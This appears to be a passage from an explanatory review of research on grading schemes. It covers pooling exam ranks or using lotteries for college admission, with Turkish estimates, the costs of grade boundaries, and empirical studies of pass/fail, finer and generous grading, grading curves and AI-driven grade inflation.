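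Competition for ranks is especially hard on students in countries that use a central exam for college admission. Krishna and colleagues describe the cram schools of China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where students learn by rote, work through practice problems and rehearse test-taking strategies. South Korean governments have repeatedly tried to limit these schools. When one law made them close at 10 p.m., some moved into residential buildings or blacked out their windows.

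Exam results also do some good, because they help to match people with the colleges and jobs that suit them. An account of a grading scheme therefore has three parts:

welfare = value of better matching + value of what people learn − cost of their effort.

### Filling colleges by rank or by lottery

Krishna and colleagues first compare matching with effort, leaving learning aside. They study an exam with so many students that each can predict almost exactly which college place her performance will earn. A student of ability a who gets a place of value y after effort c has utility ay − c, so abler students benefit more from a good college. Dividing by a gives y − c/a, where everyone values places equally but abler students find effort easier. Students make the same choices in both versions, and the same students gain or lose when the rules change.

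Let y(a) be the place that a student of ability a gets when the exam ranks everyone exactly. She could always copy a slightly less able student, bearing the same cost and getting the same place. She would value that place a little more, by y times the difference in their abilities. In equilibrium, utility must therefore rise with ability at the rate y(a). The least able student has a utility of zero, so

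utility of a student of ability a = ∫ y(s) ds, with s running from 0 to a.

A student's utility thus depends on the places that less able students get. If their places improve, they have less reason to compete for hers, so she can keep it with less work.

Suppose the values of college places are evenly spread between 0 and 1. A student of ability a, who is abler than a share F(a) of the others, then gets a place worth F(a). If F(a) = a², able students are common. The ablest student gets a place worth 1, but her effort lowers her utility by 2/3, to 1/3. If the colleges assigned places by lottery instead, nobody would need to prepare, and she could expect a place worth 1/2. She prefers the lottery, although it gives her a worse place on average.

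If F(a) = √a, able students are rare and the ablest student faces less competition. Her utility is 2/3 under the exam, so a lottery would make her worse off.

| | Many able students: exam | Many able students: lottery | Few able students: exam | Few able students: lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of places to students | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Average effort cost | 0.267 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |
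| Average utility | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Utility of the ablest student | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

When able students are common, the benefit of less effort under the lottery is four times the loss from worse matching. When able students are rare, the benefit and the loss are equal. In that case, the less able three quarters of students gain from the lottery, and the most able quarter lose the same amount in total.

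### When a shared grade helps everyone

A ministry can combine ranking with a lottery by pooling a range of ranks and drawing lots among those students for the places that group would have filled under an exact ranking. The change is a Pareto improvement if, before the draw, some students expect to be better off and none expect to be worse off. A student who welcomed the lottery may still be disappointed by the result.

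Students ranked below the group keep the same places and do the same work. Within the group, everyone now expects the average place, so utility rises with ability at a constant rate. Under exact ranks it rose at an increasing rate, because abler members got better places. So if the best performer in the group gains, everyone else in it does too. Students ranked above the group keep their places, but the effort they need to stay ahead changes. In the ay − c version, their utility changes by the same amount as the best performer's. Pooling therefore harms nobody exactly when the best performer in the group doesn't lose.

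Pooling leaves the ablest student in the group no worse off if one average of the places in the group is at least as large as another. The first average counts every student equally, and the second counts every equal step in ability equally. For the whole class, the two averages are 1/2 and 1/3 when able students are common, and 1/2 and 2/3 when they are rare, so pooling makes her worse off only in the second case. The first average is larger when many students are near the top of the group, where they would otherwise compete hard with one another. If abilities are evenly spread, the two averages are equal, so the ablest student breaks even and everyone else gains.

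If higher abilities are always rarer than lower ones, and each higher rank gets a better place, no grouping of ranks can make every student better off. Krishna and colleagues point out that this result applies to the classes in which coarse grades raise effort in the status model. Coarse grades that raise effort in these classes therefore make some students worse off. When each place is worth the same to every student, the total value of the places is fixed, so students can all gain only if the total burden of their effort falls.

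A ministry could also group colleges that aren't neighbours in quality. Suppose four equally large colleges have qualities of 1, 3, 4 and 6. The ministry could assign the top half of students by lottery to the colleges of quality 3 and 6, and the bottom half by lottery to those of quality 1 and 4. Some students in the top half would then attend a worse college than some in the bottom half. Pooling neighbouring ranks avoids this, so it should be easier to defend in public.

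### Estimates for Turkey

Krishna and colleagues apply the theory to Turkish university admissions, where students can retake the entrance exam every year and only their last attempt counts. They infer the value of each rank from students' decisions to retake the exam, since another attempt is most attractive where a slightly better rank brings a much better place. Even students with nearly perfect scores retook it, which implies that the value of places rises steeply at the very top.

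The researchers had no direct data on the cost of preparing, so they inferred it from families' choices among public, private and selective schools, with or without tutoring. They then found the distribution of ability under which each student's observed score was their best choice.

On an ability scale from 0 to 1, about half of the students are below 0.09. Within that half, the least able are relatively rare, so pooling the lowest scores can help everyone. Pooling the lowest 52 percent would help everyone regardless of how much each college was worth, as long as students agreed on how the colleges ranked. Students above the pooled group would also gain, because they could keep their places with less work.

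The ministry could extend the pooled group until its best performer neither gains nor loses. With the estimated college values, the group then includes about 63 percent of students, and average utility rises by 32 percent. The pooled students gain 83 percent on average because they stop preparing and still share the same places, while everyone above them is as well off as before. Of the policies that harm nobody, this one helps the least able students most.

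The theory assumes that luck does not affect scores, which is unrealistic for an exam that so many people retake. The researchers therefore simulated the 63 percent policy in a richer model with random scores and retaking, and it still raised students' utility regardless of their standing before high school. They also show that the theory can allow for classmates who affect one another, if each student's influence adds to that of the others.

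However, the 32 percent figure comes from the version of the model in which everyone values places equally. If more able students benefit more from good colleges, mixing students has a downside that this average leaves out. The estimates of costs and abilities also depend on students having behaved as the model assumes.

### A laboratory test

Krishna and colleagues tested the policy on 602 people in a laboratory. Each person's ability level, one of eleven based on the Turkish estimates, determined how much it cost to reach each college's admission threshold. Participants chose how much to spend on "virtual study materials" in one round without pooling and one with it. In the pooling round, anyone who spent nothing entered a lottery for the lower-ranked colleges.

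| | Predicted change in payoff | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | +20% | +18.9% |
| Low ability (should gain) | about +65% | more than +70% |
| High ability (should be unaffected) | 0% | −1.7% |

The loss came from people with an ability of 0.12, the lowest level that the policy should have left unaffected. Some of them spent nothing and entered the lottery, although they would have earned slightly more by paying for a better college. The researchers argue that these people may have liked leaving the choice to chance, and that mistakes and a taste for risk are unlikely explanations. Their old option was still available, so they may have been happier with the lottery despite earning less. Applied to the Turkish population, the results imply that at least 85 percent of applicants would gain or be unaffected, and at most 15 percent would lose slightly.

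Participants in the experiment were told the costs and thresholds, which were fixed in advance. The results therefore show that people mostly respond to pooling as predicted, but they can't show whether the estimated costs of preparing for the real exam are right. In a real contest, the thresholds would also move if many students near the boundary chose the lottery.

### The price of a grade boundary

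In the Turkish simulation, exam results serve only to fill places. Whitmeyer also counts the information's value to people who read the grades. In his model, each boundary between grades has a drawback, because people above it must work hard enough to keep those below from claiming the better grade.

Suppose quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and each unit of effort lowers the payoff of a person of quality x by 2 − x. A grade whose holders have an average quality of m is worth m to each of them and 4m² to an employer. Because the employer's value rises at an increasing rate with m, more informative grades are worth more to it on average.

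With a pass mark at the median, those who pass have an average quality of 0.75 and those who fail 0.25, so a pass is worth 0.5. It must also cost 0.5 to someone at the median, or people just below would pass as well. That person's cost factor is 1.5, so a pass has to take a third of a unit of effort. Everyone in the upper half must do this work, at an average cost factor of 1.25. The boundary therefore costs 0.5 × 1/3 × 1.25 = 0.208 per person in the whole population. In general,

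cost of a boundary = gain from crossing it × (sum of the cost factors above it ÷ cost factor at the boundary),

where the sum is per member of the population. Adding up the boundaries gives the total effort cost of any scheme:

| Scheme | Value to employer | Effort cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1.333 | 0.403 | 0.930 |
| No grades | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Pass mark at the median | 1.250 | 0.208 | 1.042 |
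| Bottom half pooled, exact quality above | 1.292 | 0.214 | 1.078 |
| Bottom 63 percent pooled, exact quality above | 1.248 | 0.161 | 1.087 |

(The value of a grade to its holder averages 0.5 under every scheme, so leaving it out doesn't affect the comparison.)

Full disclosure gives the employer the most information but has the lowest net value. The last scheme in the table is the best possible for this example, and its similarity to the Turkish figure is a coincidence. Whitmeyer gives sufficient conditions for lower censorship to be best. The example fails one of them, but his formulas still show that splitting any group above the bottom one raises net value.

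The answer also depends on how useful the information is to the employer. If a grade were worth only m² to the employer, a quarter as much, giving no grades would be best. It would yield a net value of 0.250, compared with −0.070 under full disclosure.

### Why the bottom group is cheap to merge

Suppose the school starts with full disclosure and merges only the bottom tenth. The employer loses just 0.0003, because the students in that group are nearly alike. Effort costs fall by 0.0375, more than a hundred times as much.

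The saving is large because it reaches everyone above the group. Under full disclosure, a person of quality 0.1 has to distinguish herself from people whose grades are worth as little as zero. After the merger, anyone can get the bottom grade, worth 0.05, without working. A person just above the group now gains only half as much by separating herself, so she needs about half the effort. Everyone abler builds on her level of effort, so they can also do about 0.025 units less.

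Halving the size of the merged group halves the saving but cuts the employer's loss to an eighth, so a small enough bottom group is always worth merging. Whitmeyer proves this for any smooth version of the model and finds the same when candidates compete for a single prize. Merging at the top is different because there is nobody above the group to save effort. In the example, the employer loses the same 0.0003 from merging the top tenth, but the saving is only 0.00007.

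In Xiao's model, the same kind of scheme can make students work harder because those who miss the minimum get nothing. But here the bottom grade is worth the average quality of the people who hold it, and in Turkey the pooled students would still share college places.

### If studying also teaches

If students learn something useful by preparing, the effect on these results depends on who benefits.

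Suppose studying gives a student lasting benefits that she values at a quarter of its cost. Students will then compete until the cost net of those benefits is as high as before, so the full cost rises by a third. Their utility and their gain from pooling are unchanged. The same reasoning applies to the effort costs in Whitmeyer's model. If some studying is worthwhile for its own sake, students will continue to do it without competition, and pooling will remove only the studying beyond that.

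Krishna and colleagues accordingly define effort costs as net of any direct benefit. Their Turkish estimates allow for learning that families valued, because they infer the costs from families' own choices. They consider the model less suitable where school grades and other useful activities count towards admission. Even there, the last hours of work may be wasteful. They cite Bodoh-Creed and Hickman's study of American college admissions, which allows for productive effort and still finds that most of the effort is wasteful for most students.

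The comparison between the lottery and the exam changes if other people benefit from the learning, or if students underestimate its later value to them. In the class with many able students, the lottery is no longer better overall if these uncounted benefits exceed three quarters of the burden of effort. With few able students, any such benefit makes the exam better overall. The whole 32 percent gain in Turkey comes from saved effort, so it would disappear if the lost studying were worth as much to others as the burden it placed on the students.

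In the example based on Whitmeyer's model, if effort had uncounted benefits worth half its cost, the best size for the merged bottom group would fall from 63 to 44 percent. Full disclosure would be best only if those benefits covered the entire cost, but it would be better than giving no grades once they covered about 17 percent. The case for abolishing grades is therefore much weaker than the case for merging a few at the bottom.

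### Numbers or letters

Grades can also affect students by encouraging or discouraging them. *What is Best for Students, Numerical Scores or Letter Grades?* (Micha, Sekar and Shah, 2024) studies this effect without competition for rank. In the model, each student has a usual level of performance, and luck moves her score above or below it. A grade above that level raises it for the next test, and a grade below lowers it. Students treat a letter grade as the midpoint of the scores it covers.

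Suppose one letter covers scores from 80 to 90, so students treat it as 85. A student who usually scores 85 gets an 81. The number would discourage her, but the letter matches her usual score. Another student, who usually scores 91, gets an 89. The number is only 2 points below what she expects, while the letter is 6 points below.

If students and scores are spread symmetrically, the average change after one test is

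½ × (strength of encouragement − strength of discouragement) × average distance between grade and usual level.

Micha and colleagues cite evidence that bad news affects people more than good news. If so, the best scheme keeps grades close to students' usual levels. Numerical grades generally do this better than letter grades, as long as luck plays a small part.

In simulations of 5,000 students, number grades were better with two tests, but letter grades were better with six if discouragement was the stronger force. With four tests, number grades were better whichever force was stronger. The result can reverse with more tests because a student who keeps getting the same letter gradually moves towards its midpoint, after which the letter neither encourages nor discourages her.

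A rough calculation with eight letters and the simulation's values shows how this works, assuming that encouragement is 0.2 and discouragement 0.5, and ignoring students who move into another grade by luck. Under letters, average performance is about 0.5 marks below its starting level after the first test and 0.6 below after the second, because students above a midpoint fall towards it faster than those below it rise. The students below then catch up, and the gap narrows to about 0.5 by the fifth test. Under numbers, each test lowers the average by another 0.18 marks, for a total of 0.9 after five tests.

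These differences are less than a mark out of 100, and the model measures performance without counting the cost of effort. *Grade reporting and student performance* (Arora and Wright, 2021) reports a field experiment that found no overall difference in performance between students who received letter grades and those who received number grades. The effect varied with gender and earlier performance, so the choice may still matter for some students.

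## What happened when grading changed

The field experiment that found no overall difference between letters and numbers changed only the form of students' results. Colleges, teachers and governments have also changed how informative grades are and how easy high grades are to get. A college that replaces letters with pass or fail makes its grades coarser. A teacher who gives A's for work that used to earn B's makes grades more generous, but may sort students just as finely as before.

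Either change makes effort harder to measure. If a school gives more A's after a reform, its students may be working harder or its teachers may have lowered their standards. The most useful studies therefore use a measure of performance that the change in grading did not affect.

### Letter grades that employers can't see

In fall 2014 Wellesley College, a women's college in Massachusetts, stopped putting letter grades from students' first semester on their transcripts. The transcript shows a pass for any grade from A to D. Instructors still record letter grades, and the college tells students their grades privately. According to the college's *Shadow Grading Policy*, one aim is to shift attention from grades to "intellectual engagement."

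The published grades became much coarser, but instructors kept using the full scale. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2022), in *Making the (Letter) Grade*, used the unpublished letters to measure how performance changed. They took 38,214 first-semester course results from 2004 to 2019, fitted separate trends to the years before and after the policy, and measured the jump between them. The unpublished grades fell by 0.13 points on a scale where an A is worth 4, or 23 percent of a standard deviation. A's and A-minuses became less common, and grades below a B became more common.

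Grades could also have fallen for reasons other than lower effort. Students took more science and maths courses, where grades are lower, but this accounts for less than 0.01 of the fall. Worse teaching would have affected everyone in a course, yet older students in the same courses did as well as before. First-semester students' grades went from 3 percent above those of their older classmates to 4 percent below.

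Instructors might also have marked first-semester students more harshly. Butcher and colleagues consider this unlikely because instructors had nothing to gain from it and risked bad course evaluations. Evaluations didn't fall, although they had fallen in 2004 when the college capped average grades. Still, instructors knew that these students' letter grades no longer appeared on transcripts, so some may have stopped giving borderline students the higher grade.

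The study did not measure effort directly, but in a 2017 survey, instructors complained that first-semester students missed more classes, prepared less for exams and passed up chances to rewrite papers for a better grade. Some noticed this mainly in the second half of the semester, when students may have felt sure of passing. MIT made the opposite change, replacing pass/fail with letter grades in the spring of the first year, and spring grades rose.

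The fall at Wellesley is small compared with what the pass-mark models predict. In those models, nobody does more than the pass mark requires. At Wellesley a D was enough to pass, but the average stayed above a B. Students still saw their letter grades and needed the material for later courses, and many presumably wanted to learn it.

The University of Michigan decided in 2026 to drop grades in the first semester. Its student body president, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *To improve student mental health, University of Michigan decides to deep-six grades* (2026), doubted that he would have worked as hard under pass/fail, but thought he would have learned more. Wellesley's policy had no clear effect on students' overall grade averages. The letter grades there show no evidence of better learning, though they measure only what instructors chose to grade.

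### Sweden's move from three passing grades to five

From 2011, Swedish pupils entering eighth grade received one of five passing grades instead of one of three. Collins and Lundstedt (2024), in *The effects of more informative grading on student outcomes*, found that these pupils were less likely to finish high school.

Swedish children start school according to the calendar year of their birth, so those born in January 1997 got the new grades and those born in December 1996 got the old ones. January children are also the oldest in their class and usually do better. The researchers therefore measured the normal January advantage in four other years and subtracted it. An earlier version of the study, in Collins (2022), *Essays on instruction time, grades and parental investments in education*, covers about 546,000 students and gives these results:

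| Outcome | Share before the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated from high school | 79% | −2.6 points |
| Graduated from an academic track | 46% | −3.5 points |
| Graduated from a science or technology track | 17% | −2.0 points |
| Studied science or technology at university by age 21 | 8% | −1.4 points |

Some of the fall in graduation may be ordinary variation. When the researchers applied the same method to years without a grading change, they found a fall of 1.6 points in one of those years.

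The reform also made the top grades harder to get. Under the old scale, excellent work in one part of a subject could make up for weaker work in another, but the new scale gave an A only to pupils who met every requirement for it. A pupil who met the A standard in three areas and the C standard in a fourth would probably have received the top grade before, but now got a B. The Swedish results therefore combine the effects of finer and stricter grading.

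Discouragement is the most likely explanation. In an international survey, the share of Swedish 15-year-olds who thought they were good or very good at school fell by 19 percentage points relative to the trend in Denmark and Norway, from a baseline of 58 percent. More Swedish students also reported trouble sleeping. In the ranking models, students already know their own ability, so finer grades affect them only by changing the rewards. Swedish students, however, seem to have learned from their grades that they were less able than they had thought.

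The study can't show whether pupils worked less in the classes where they received the new grades. The scale changed, so grades from before and after the reform can't be compared, and the researchers had no record of study time.

### Danish students who lost marks by chance

A Danish reform changed students' grades without giving them new information about their ability. In 2007 the government replaced a scale of ten grades with one of seven, and schools converted the first-year grades of students already partway through high school. The conversion lowered some grades more than others. For example, a 5 became a 0, while a 10 stayed a 10.

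Hvidman and Sievertsen (2019), in *High-Stakes Grades and Student Behavior*, give an example of two students who both had an average of 8.0. The first had grades of 5, 5, 6, 11 and 13, and the second had 3, 5, 10, 11 and 11. After the conversion, their averages were 5.2 and 6.8. These averages mattered because Danish universities admit students almost entirely on their high school grades.

To explain how students might respond, the researchers write the chance of admission as

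1 − e^(−(as + u)),

where a is ability, s is effort and u is luck. Suppose that a student values admission at 1, that each unit of effort costs her η, and that she cares about nothing else. She then works until a × e^(−(as + u)) = η. This condition fixes the sum as + u, so any bad luck leads her to do just enough extra work to cancel it. A student who also studies for her own satisfaction makes up only part of the loss.

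Among 26,759 students, those whose first-year average fell by one standard deviation got later grades that were 8 percent of a standard deviation higher. That is a large response, because the conversion affected only about three of each student's first-year grades, and students had about 30 more grades to come. By the researchers' rough calculation, students made up about 80 percent of the loss.

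Part of the improvement came from sympathetic marking by teachers. On written exams marked by outsiders, the gain was only 4 percent of a standard deviation, which by the same calculation offsets about 40 percent of the loss. But students also earned less from part-time jobs, which suggests that they spent more time studying. They were 2 percentage points more likely to finish a university degree within six years of leaving high school.

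The comparison is valid only if unlucky students were otherwise like lucky ones. The two groups had similar family backgrounds and earlier grades. Applying the same conversion to three earlier year groups, whose grades had not actually changed, produced almost no effects. The data exclude students who dropped out.

The reform reduced the number of grades, but the Danish study compares students who were all on the new scale. It therefore tests the effect of more generous grades rather than the effect of having fewer grades. Students who got a better grade by luck worked less afterwards.

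### Curves and fixed standards

Experiments on grading curves have found smaller effects than the theory might suggest. *Does Relative Grading Help Male Students?*, by Onderstal, Czibor and colleagues, compares a curve with a fixed standard at a Dutch university. Preparation and exam results changed little, except among borderline students. In a discussion paper on the same experiment, van Praag and her colleagues report that the more motivated men scored higher under the curve, but women did not.

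We can also test the theory by keeping the curve and changing the number of competitors. In the class of two, where first place was worth 10 more than second, a student with a cost type of 0.4 put in 9.2 units of effort. Suppose instead that a very large class is graded on a curve, with the better grade going to the top half. In a class this size, the luck of who your classmates are hardly matters, so each student can predict which half she will be in. The student in the middle, with a cost type of 0.5, would put in up to 20 units for a grade worth 10 more. More able students must match that effort to stay ahead, and less able students give up. The student with a cost type of 0.4 more than doubles her effort to 20 units, while one with a cost type of 0.8 cuts hers from 2.2 to zero.

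*Grading on a Curve, and other Effects of Group Size* (Andreoni and Brownback, 2014) tested this prediction in a laboratory. It compared contests between two people for one prize with contests between 20 people for ten prizes. In the larger contests, less skilled participants put in less effort and more skilled participants put in more. The prizes also went more reliably to the most skilled.

Brownback (2018), in *A classroom experiment on effort allocation under relative grading*, varied the size of the group against which he graded students in an economics course. In larger groups, all but the least able students put in more effort, and effort rose overall. This suggests that a teacher who uses a curve can get more work from students by grading several small sections together. The experiment doesn't show whether a curve is better than a fixed standard, because every student was graded on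 a curve.

### Generous averages and easy passes

A teacher can grade all students generously or only those who would otherwise fail. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A's, Less Pay*, measure both kinds. They predict each high school student's grade from test scores, earlier grades and other records. A teacher has high average generosity if her students' grades are better than predicted, and is lenient at the pass mark if more of them pass than predicted.

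The data cover Los Angeles from 2004 to 2013, when little more than half of students graduated, and Maryland from 2013 to 2023, when about nine in ten did. The table shows what happened to students whose teacher was one standard deviation more generous in each way:

| Later outcome | Higher average grades | Easier passes |
|---|---|---|
| Maths score, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations | −0.001 |
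| English score, Los Angeles | −0.020 standard deviations | +0.003 |
| English score, Maryland | −0.006 standard deviations | +0.002 |
| High school graduation, Los Angeles | −0.8 points | +0.6 points |
| High school graduation, Maryland | −0.1 points | +0.2 points |

Higher average grades lowered later test scores in Los Angeles, but the effects in Maryland were much smaller, and maths scores there didn't change. Easier passes helped some students graduate but didn't clearly change their scores. In Maryland, where the researchers could follow students after high school, those with generous teachers were less likely to go to college and earned less. Easier passes sent more students to two-year colleges but slightly reduced the number who completed four-year degrees.

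Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher whose average grading generosity is one standard deviation higher lowers her students' lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year she teaches. This makes sense only as a total for all her students. Six years after high school, students who had had a more generous English teacher earned about $180 a year less, out of an average of $18,000, which would come to roughly $7,000 per student over 40 years. The Hechinger Report described an earlier figure of $160,000 as the loss to a single student, far more than these earnings data imply.

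Generous graders may also teach better or worse than other teachers, so the researchers adjust for each teacher's *value-added*, a measure of how much her students' test scores improve. If generous grading itself leads students to learn less in her class, this adjustment removes part of the effect. Without it, the fall in later maths scores in Los Angeles more than doubles, to 0.053 standard deviations. The true effect could lie between the adjusted and unadjusted figures. The two kinds of generosity are also hard to separate in Los Angeles, where their correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.36 in Maryland.

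Most other evidence on generous grading is consistent with this. In *Making the Grade*, Gershenson, Holt and Tyner found that pupils of algebra teachers who graded more strictly learned more in that course and in later maths courses. But Morrill cites a 2025 study in which McKenzie and Allensworth found that lenient grading slightly improved later outcomes once they held teachers' effectiveness fixed.

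Unlike these studies of teachers, Babcock's 2010 study measured how long students worked, using course evaluations in which students reported their study time and expected grade. Morrill reports that Babcock found students in the same course with the same instructor studied about half as much when the class expected an A as when it expected a C. Easy grading may explain this, but some classes may also have found the material easy, which would have raised their expected grades and reduced the time they needed. Few reforms change grades by as much as the difference between a C and an A, so their effects on study time should be smaller.

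Collins found that policies that produced more first-class degrees at English universities did not change graduates' average salaries, although salaries rose among the lowest-paid tenth. Six months after graduation, fewer graduates were in full-time work and more had gone on to further study. The hiring experiment, in which inflated A's raised the average wage offer, may therefore overstate what universities can gain by relabelling grades.

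### Better grades with less work

Grades can also rise when neither teachers nor students try to raise them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) studied 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. Some courses had always set more writing and coding, the tasks that generative AI does best. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the share of A's in these courses rose by 13 percentage points more than in courses that set less of this work.

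The increase was larger where homework counted for more of the grade. If AI had helped students learn, or if better students had moved into these courses, grades should have risen just as much where in-class exams counted for more. Grades did not rise similarly in courses with many oral presentations, which AI can't give for a student. The most likely explanation is that AI did some of the students' work.

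Letter grades were a reasonable measure of performance in the Wellesley study, which ended before ChatGPT was released. A college that repeated the study now would need supervised exams, because students who worked less under pass/fail could still hand in good essays by using AI.

### Do abler and less able students respond in opposite directions?

Many models predict that a change in grading makes some students work harder and others work less. To test this, researchers need to report results separately by students' ability before the change. The Swedish study of finer grades compared students by gender, parents' income and education, and immigrant background, and found no clear differences in high school outcomes, but it did not compare them by earlier achievement. Babcock's result is for whole classes, so it can't be used to test the prediction either.

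Three of the studies split students into a less able and a more able half:

| Change in grading | Outcome | Less able half | More able half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellesley, letters replaced by pass/fail | First-semester grades | Larger fall | −0.12 points |
| Denmark, average lowered by one standard deviation | Later grades | +0.03 standard deviations | +0.10 standard deviations |
| Los Angeles, higher average grades | Later maths score | −0.026 standard deviations | −0.026 standard deviations |
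| Los Angeles, easier passes | High school graduation | +0.7 points | +0.1 points |

Effort and disclosure moved in the same direction every time. The models would predict this at Wellesley, because a pass mark of D removed almost every grade boundary that students had been working to cross. Butcher and colleagues note that earlier theory predicted a weaker standard would mainly affect able students, yet grades fell at least as much among students with weaker maths skills.

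In Denmark, the more able half of students improved more, perhaps because most universities' entry requirements are in the upper part of the grade range. But on externally marked exams, the difference between the two halves was small enough to be due to chance, and the less able half appeared to cut back more on paid work. In Los Angeles, making it easier to pass didn't raise the later test scores of the less able half. More of them graduated, probably because they got credit for courses they would otherwise have failed rather than because they studied harder.

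Comparing the abler and less able halves of a class can also hide a reversal. In the weak class of three, a larger second prize makes the ablest 13 percent of students work less and everyone else work more. The formula for that class implies that average effort rises by 0.18 units in the abler half and by 0.36 in the less able half for each extra unit of second prize. A researcher who compared only the two halves would conclude that everyone had worked harder. Testing the prediction properly would require results for narrower ability groups, especially near the top.

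One Swedish study, Facchinello's *The Impact of Early Grading on Academic Choices*, did find that able and less able pupils responded in opposite ways. It used an earlier reform that postponed the age at which pupils first received grades. Able pupils who got grades early later earned better ones and were more likely to choose academic courses, while less able pupils earned worse ones and were less likely to choose those courses. The explanation is again that pupils learned about their own ability.

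The experiments on grading curves come closest to the models because the researchers changed the competition without changing teaching or standards. As predicted, larger groups discouraged the least able students and motivated the more able. However, the experiments varied the number of competitors, not the number of grades. A direct test would give students of known ability the same exam, rank them the same way, and change only which ranks share a grade.
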